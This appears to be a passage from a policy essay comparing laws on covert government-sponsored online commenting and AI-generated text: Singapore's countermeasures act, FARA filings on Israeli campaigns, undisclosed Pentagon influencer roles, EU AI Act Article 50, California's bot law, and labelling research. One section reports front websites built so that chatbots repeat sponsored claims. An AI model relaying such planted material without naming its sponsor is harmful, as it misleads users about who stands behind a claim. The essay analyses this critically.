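Singapore's Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Act of 2021 relies more on ministerial orders than on routine labels. If the home affairs minister suspects a covert foreign campaign, the minister can order a platform to block accounts, hand over information or carry a government notice. People the authorities designate as politically significant must report large political donations and foreign affiliations to the state each year. Taking part in covert foreign interference online can lead to prison.

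In July 2024 Singapore's government used the Act to make five platforms block 95 accounts that it linked to Guo Wengui, an exiled Chinese businessman. Readers in Singapore learned of the suspected sponsor from a ministry announcement. The accounts had been posting about the country's change of prime minister only that spring, so the exposure came much faster than most elsewhere.

But the public had to rely on the ministry's judgment, and critics have argued that the Act is broad enough to catch people with ordinary foreign contacts. Because the Act concerns foreign principals, it also doesn't require Singapore's own ministries to disclose anything they might post under false names.

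### What the Israeli filings revealed

In September 2025, FARA filings revealed two Israeli campaigns in the United States. Both ran through the German branch of Havas, a French advertising group.

One was an influencer campaign called the Esther Project. JTA's *Inside Israel's 'Esther Project'* (2025) reported that a new Delaware firm, Bridges Partners, could receive up to $900,000 to recruit American influencers to post 25 to 30 times a month each. The contract allowed up to $250,000 a month for fees, production and agency costs. *The Eighth Front*, a 2026 study by the Quincy Institute, a think tank critical of Israel's campaign, put the planned number of influencers at 14 to 18. Even if 18 people each posted 30 times a month, the full $250,000 would come to about $460 a post. That is thousands of times what Cyber Front Z paid for a comment, though the influencers already had an audience.

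The filings listed the client, the price and the quota, but not the influencers' names. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, complained to the Justice Department that none of the influencers had registered and that the only listed agent was a co-owner of the firm. Readers of the filings could tell that Israel was paying for posts, but not which ones. The Quincy Institute says that the paid influencers did not disclose their ties to Israel, but outsiders can't check this without knowing who the influencers are. Bridges Partners, Havas and the Israeli government did not immediately respond to JTA's questions.

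Brad Parscale's firm, Clock Tower X, runs the other campaign. Parscale once managed Donald Trump's presidential campaign. Sludge's *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (2025) reports that the original contract was worth $6 million through the end of 2025. The Quincy Institute gives a later total of $46.5 million over one year. The firm promised 100 pieces of content a month and 5,000 variations on them, which JTA thought would probably require automation.

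Part of the contract is meant to influence chatbots' answers. Clock Tower X built at least 11 websites, with names such as Paxpoint and Allyvia, for AI systems to find and repeat. The sites look independent at first glance but carry a sponsor statement, according to the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT*. On a page it filed in February, Clock Tower X (2026) states that it distributes the page "on behalf of the State of Israel".

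Someone who asks a chatbot about Israel may never see that statement, because the chatbot could repeat a claim from one of the websites without naming the sponsor. The EPA's supporters similarly passed on its message without identifying the agency as the author. Parscale's team says popular AI systems have begun using the material, but it refused to provide data.

The firm's compliance also appears patchy. Since November 2025, Americans have received text messages from groups called Friends for Peace and Partners in Peace that link to Clock Tower X's websites and videos. A lawyer who specialises in FARA said the messages should have disclosed that they were part of an Israeli campaign.

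Even so, FARA made the 2025 contracts public within months, because the contractors were American firms with a legal duty to register. It had not exposed the 2024 campaign by STOIC, an Israeli firm, which reporters and technology companies uncovered. Publicity also had an effect. SKDK, a public relations firm, had a $600,000 Israeli contract whose filing mentioned a "bot-based program" to amplify posts. SKDK said its work had been only media relations, but it ended the contract a day after Sludge reported on the program.

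### Influencers on the Pentagon's books

In August 2026 The Washington Post reported that the Pentagon had given government roles to several conservative veterans with large online followings without disclosing it. The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran the article, as *Pentagon secretly installs military influencers in civilian roles* (2026). It names Rob Maness (about 135,000 followers on X), Kurt Schlichter (about 620,000) and Thomas Anderson (about 323,000). Pentagon records showed official civilian email addresses for all three, although Anderson's had disappeared by late August.

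The three had praised Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth or attacked his critics. In July, the Post published a letter in which Maness defended Hegseth and described himself only as a retired Air Force officer. Another influencer, Jennica Pounds, had worked for the Pentagon since July, but this became public only after an online quarrel with a State Department official.

A Pentagon spokesperson declined to say whether Maness, Schlichter or Anderson drew a salary or to describe their roles. Maness and Schlichter did not respond. Anderson said after publication that his government work had ended on 26 July, that it was "exclusively limited" to a task force on military colleges, and that no government source had ever paid him for anything he wrote. The UnPopulist reported a similar denial from D'Ortona, an influencer linked to Hegseth's office, who said the Pentagon doesn't pay anyone to "post stories".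 The department had promised to be the most transparent in its history, but by early September it had not held a formal press briefing for nearly four months, according to Axios' *Pentagon turmoil deepens as Hegseth consolidates control* (2026).

The evidence shows undisclosed government roles, but it doesn't show that officials ordered the posts. This distinction matters under the propaganda ban. In 2010 GAO cleared the government over a contractor who had published opinion pieces on health care, because the agency had not procured his opinions and they were not part of his contract. Anderson's defence fits that decision closely. If an official asked for particular posts or public money paid for them, the 2005 decision on education commentary would be the better precedent. The reported facts don't establish which decision applies.

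Someone who sincerely admires the defence secretary can still be expected to mention that they work for his department, since readers have an interest in knowing. The propaganda ban doesn't require this disclosure, because it covers messages the government produced or bought, not every opinion of the people it pays.

### The EU's rules on AI text

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which requires disclosure of AI use, has applied since 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems*, 2026). The Digital Omnibus, an amending law from July, kept that date but gave some companies more time for one duty. Providers of AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video must put machine-readable marks on the output, and those with systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, which *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*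 (2026) calls a "four-month grace period". The law did not delay the other duties, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

Those marks are for software to read, so a person looking at a comment wouldn't see one unless the platform checked for it and displayed the result. Someone running an open-weight model privately could also leave the marks out, although the law makes no exception for open models.

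The disclosure duty most relevant to paid commenting falls on the "deployer", the person or body using the AI. A deployer who publishes AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that a machine generated it. These matters include politics, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*. It is less clear whether one grateful sentence about police patrols is meant to "inform the public".

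Under a large exception, the deployer doesn't need a label if somebody holds editorial responsibility for the text and it has gone through either human review or editorial control. A quick glance isn't enough, so an officer who approves fifty comments in a minute would presumably fail this test, though one who rewrites each comment might pass.

A covert operator would find it harder to take editorial responsibility. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, the public should be able to easily find the responsible person's identity and contact details, according to McCann FitzGerald's *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on Transparency Obligations*. On that reading, the police office in the example would have to either label its comment as AI-written, which would leave the sponsor hidden, or publicly take responsibility for it, which would reveal the sponsor. Guidelines don't bind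 courts, though, and an operator using a fake persona could also name a fake editor.

The Act covers governments because its definition of a deployer includes public authorities. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* explains that a body remains the deployer when freelancers or contractors operate the system under its responsibility and control, so a ministry can't avoid the duty by hiring them. But the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the duty to label text has a further exception for law enforcement. Many of the sponsors in the documented cases were soldiers, spies or police. The law enforcement exception requires legal authority to use the system against crime, so it is unlikely to cover comments praising police patrols, but an intelligence service might be exempt from the Act altogether.

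Enforcement could again create a conflict of interest. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the Omnibus, gives the EU's AI Office exclusive control over some systems but leaves most other deployers to national authorities. A ministry that flooded its own country's forums with AI-written comments would therefore usually answer to a regulator in that country. Each member state also decides to what extent its public authorities can be fined.

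According to Conventus Law's analysis of the draft guidelines, platforms that only distribute content others generate have no labelling duty under Article 50. They have separate duties under the Digital Services Act.

### California's bot law

California's bot law, in effect since July 2019, applies to government bodies as well as private parties. As enacted, it forbids using a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, if the purpose is to deceive them about the content in order to sell something or influence a vote. A bot's operator can comply by clearly disclosing that it is a bot.

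A bot is an account whose posts or actions are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person". This definition reasonably described the automated accounts of 2018, but it poorly fits the operations that OpenAI and Anthropic have exposed, most of which still relied on people. An operator could argue that the posts were the result of a person, even if a model had written every word.

The law would be more relevant to an AI agent that ran an account by itself. Even then, it would not cover comments that praised the police or changed the subject from a riot unless prosecutors could show that the comments were meant to influence an election.

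### Where the example comment falls

The table applies each rule to a paid comment that a model wrote and an official approved, assuming the comment's readers are in the rule's jurisdiction.

| Rule | If that place's own government ordered the comment | If a foreign government ordered it |
|---|---|---|
| US propaganda ban | Unlawful if a federal agency hid its role | Not covered |
| FARA | Not covered | Sponsor statement and filing required, if the agent works in the United States |
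| Singapore's Act | Not covered | The minister can order platforms to act, and the operators may have committed a crime |
| Article 50 of the AI Act | AI label required unless the human review is substantial and someone takes editorial responsibility; security bodies may be exempt | The same on paper, but hard to enforce abroad |
| California's bot law | Probably not covered, because a person controls the account | Probably not covered, for the same reason |

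Only the US ban clearly covers a government that hides its authorship from its own citizens, and it applies whether a person or a machine wrote the text. The European rule might also apply to such a comment, but it might require only an AI label. None of the five rules would cover Malaysia's police.

### Anonymous critics and false accusations

Compulsory disclosure can also harm the people it is meant to protect. In 1995 the US Supreme Court overturned a fine on Margaret McIntyre for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax in Ohio. It held that anonymity can protect unpopular speakers from retaliation. The young Malaysians who kept their political talk offline for fear of prosecution would have had even more to fear if commenters had been required to identify themselves to the state.

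From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify users' identities before letting them post, which took away ordinary users' anonymity on those sites. The Constitutional Court struck down the rule in August 2012. The intelligence service was running its covert campaign during part of that period, and its agents stayed anonymous. Much of the campaign was on Twitter, which the rule didn't cover.

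A law that required only public bodies and their contractors to identify themselves would not unmask citizens who speak without a sponsor. The US propaganda ban already works this way. Broader laws are dangerous when they let officials decide who counts as someone's agent. Russia, for example, uses its foreign agent law to discredit critics by forcing journalists and activists it has designated to put a conspicuous notice, resembling a sponsor disclosure, on everything they publish.

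Platforms' labels can also be wrong. In April 2023 Twitter marked the American broadcaster NPR as "state-affiliated", a term it had used for outlets such as RT, although NPR has editorial independence and got only a small share of its money from the federal government. An unknown commenter wrongly marked as state-linked probably wouldn't have NPR's means to protest publicly.

### How labels change belief

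Readers can believe an AI label and still be persuaded. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. They told some participants that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Almost 95 per cent of those who saw a label believed it. The messages moved opinion by nearly 10 percentage points on average, and the labels did not significantly change that effect.

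This result may not carry over to the comment about police patrols. A policy argument can be good whoever wrote it, but "our street feels much safer" is testimony, which is worthless if the commenter doesn't live there. An AI label might therefore reduce the credibility of a fake neighbour's comment more than that of a policy essay, but it would equally hurt the credibility of a real neighbour who had used a chatbot.

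Altay and Gilardi found a drawback to AI labels in *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even If True or Human-Made* (2024). In two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain, labelling a headline as AI-generated made it seem less accurate and made people less willing to share it, even when it was true or written by a person. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false.

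Some evidence suggests that naming the sponsor helps. *State Media Warning Labels Can Counteract the Effects of Foreign Misinformation* (Nassetta and Gross, 2020) found that a label identifying a foreign state-controlled outlet could offset the effect of its misinformation, but only if viewers noticed the label. The experiments concerned media channels, though, and a small tag under one comment among dozens would be easier to miss.

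Labelling some messages can also change how people read the rest. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found in *The Implied Truth Effect* that when some false headlines carried warnings, people were more likely to believe the false headlines without them. Nobody has shown that AI labels on comments have the same effect, but it is a plausible risk. Honest users would be the most likely to comply with a labelling rule, while a government already lying about who its commenters were would have little reason to. Readers might then take its unlabelled comments for the work of real people.
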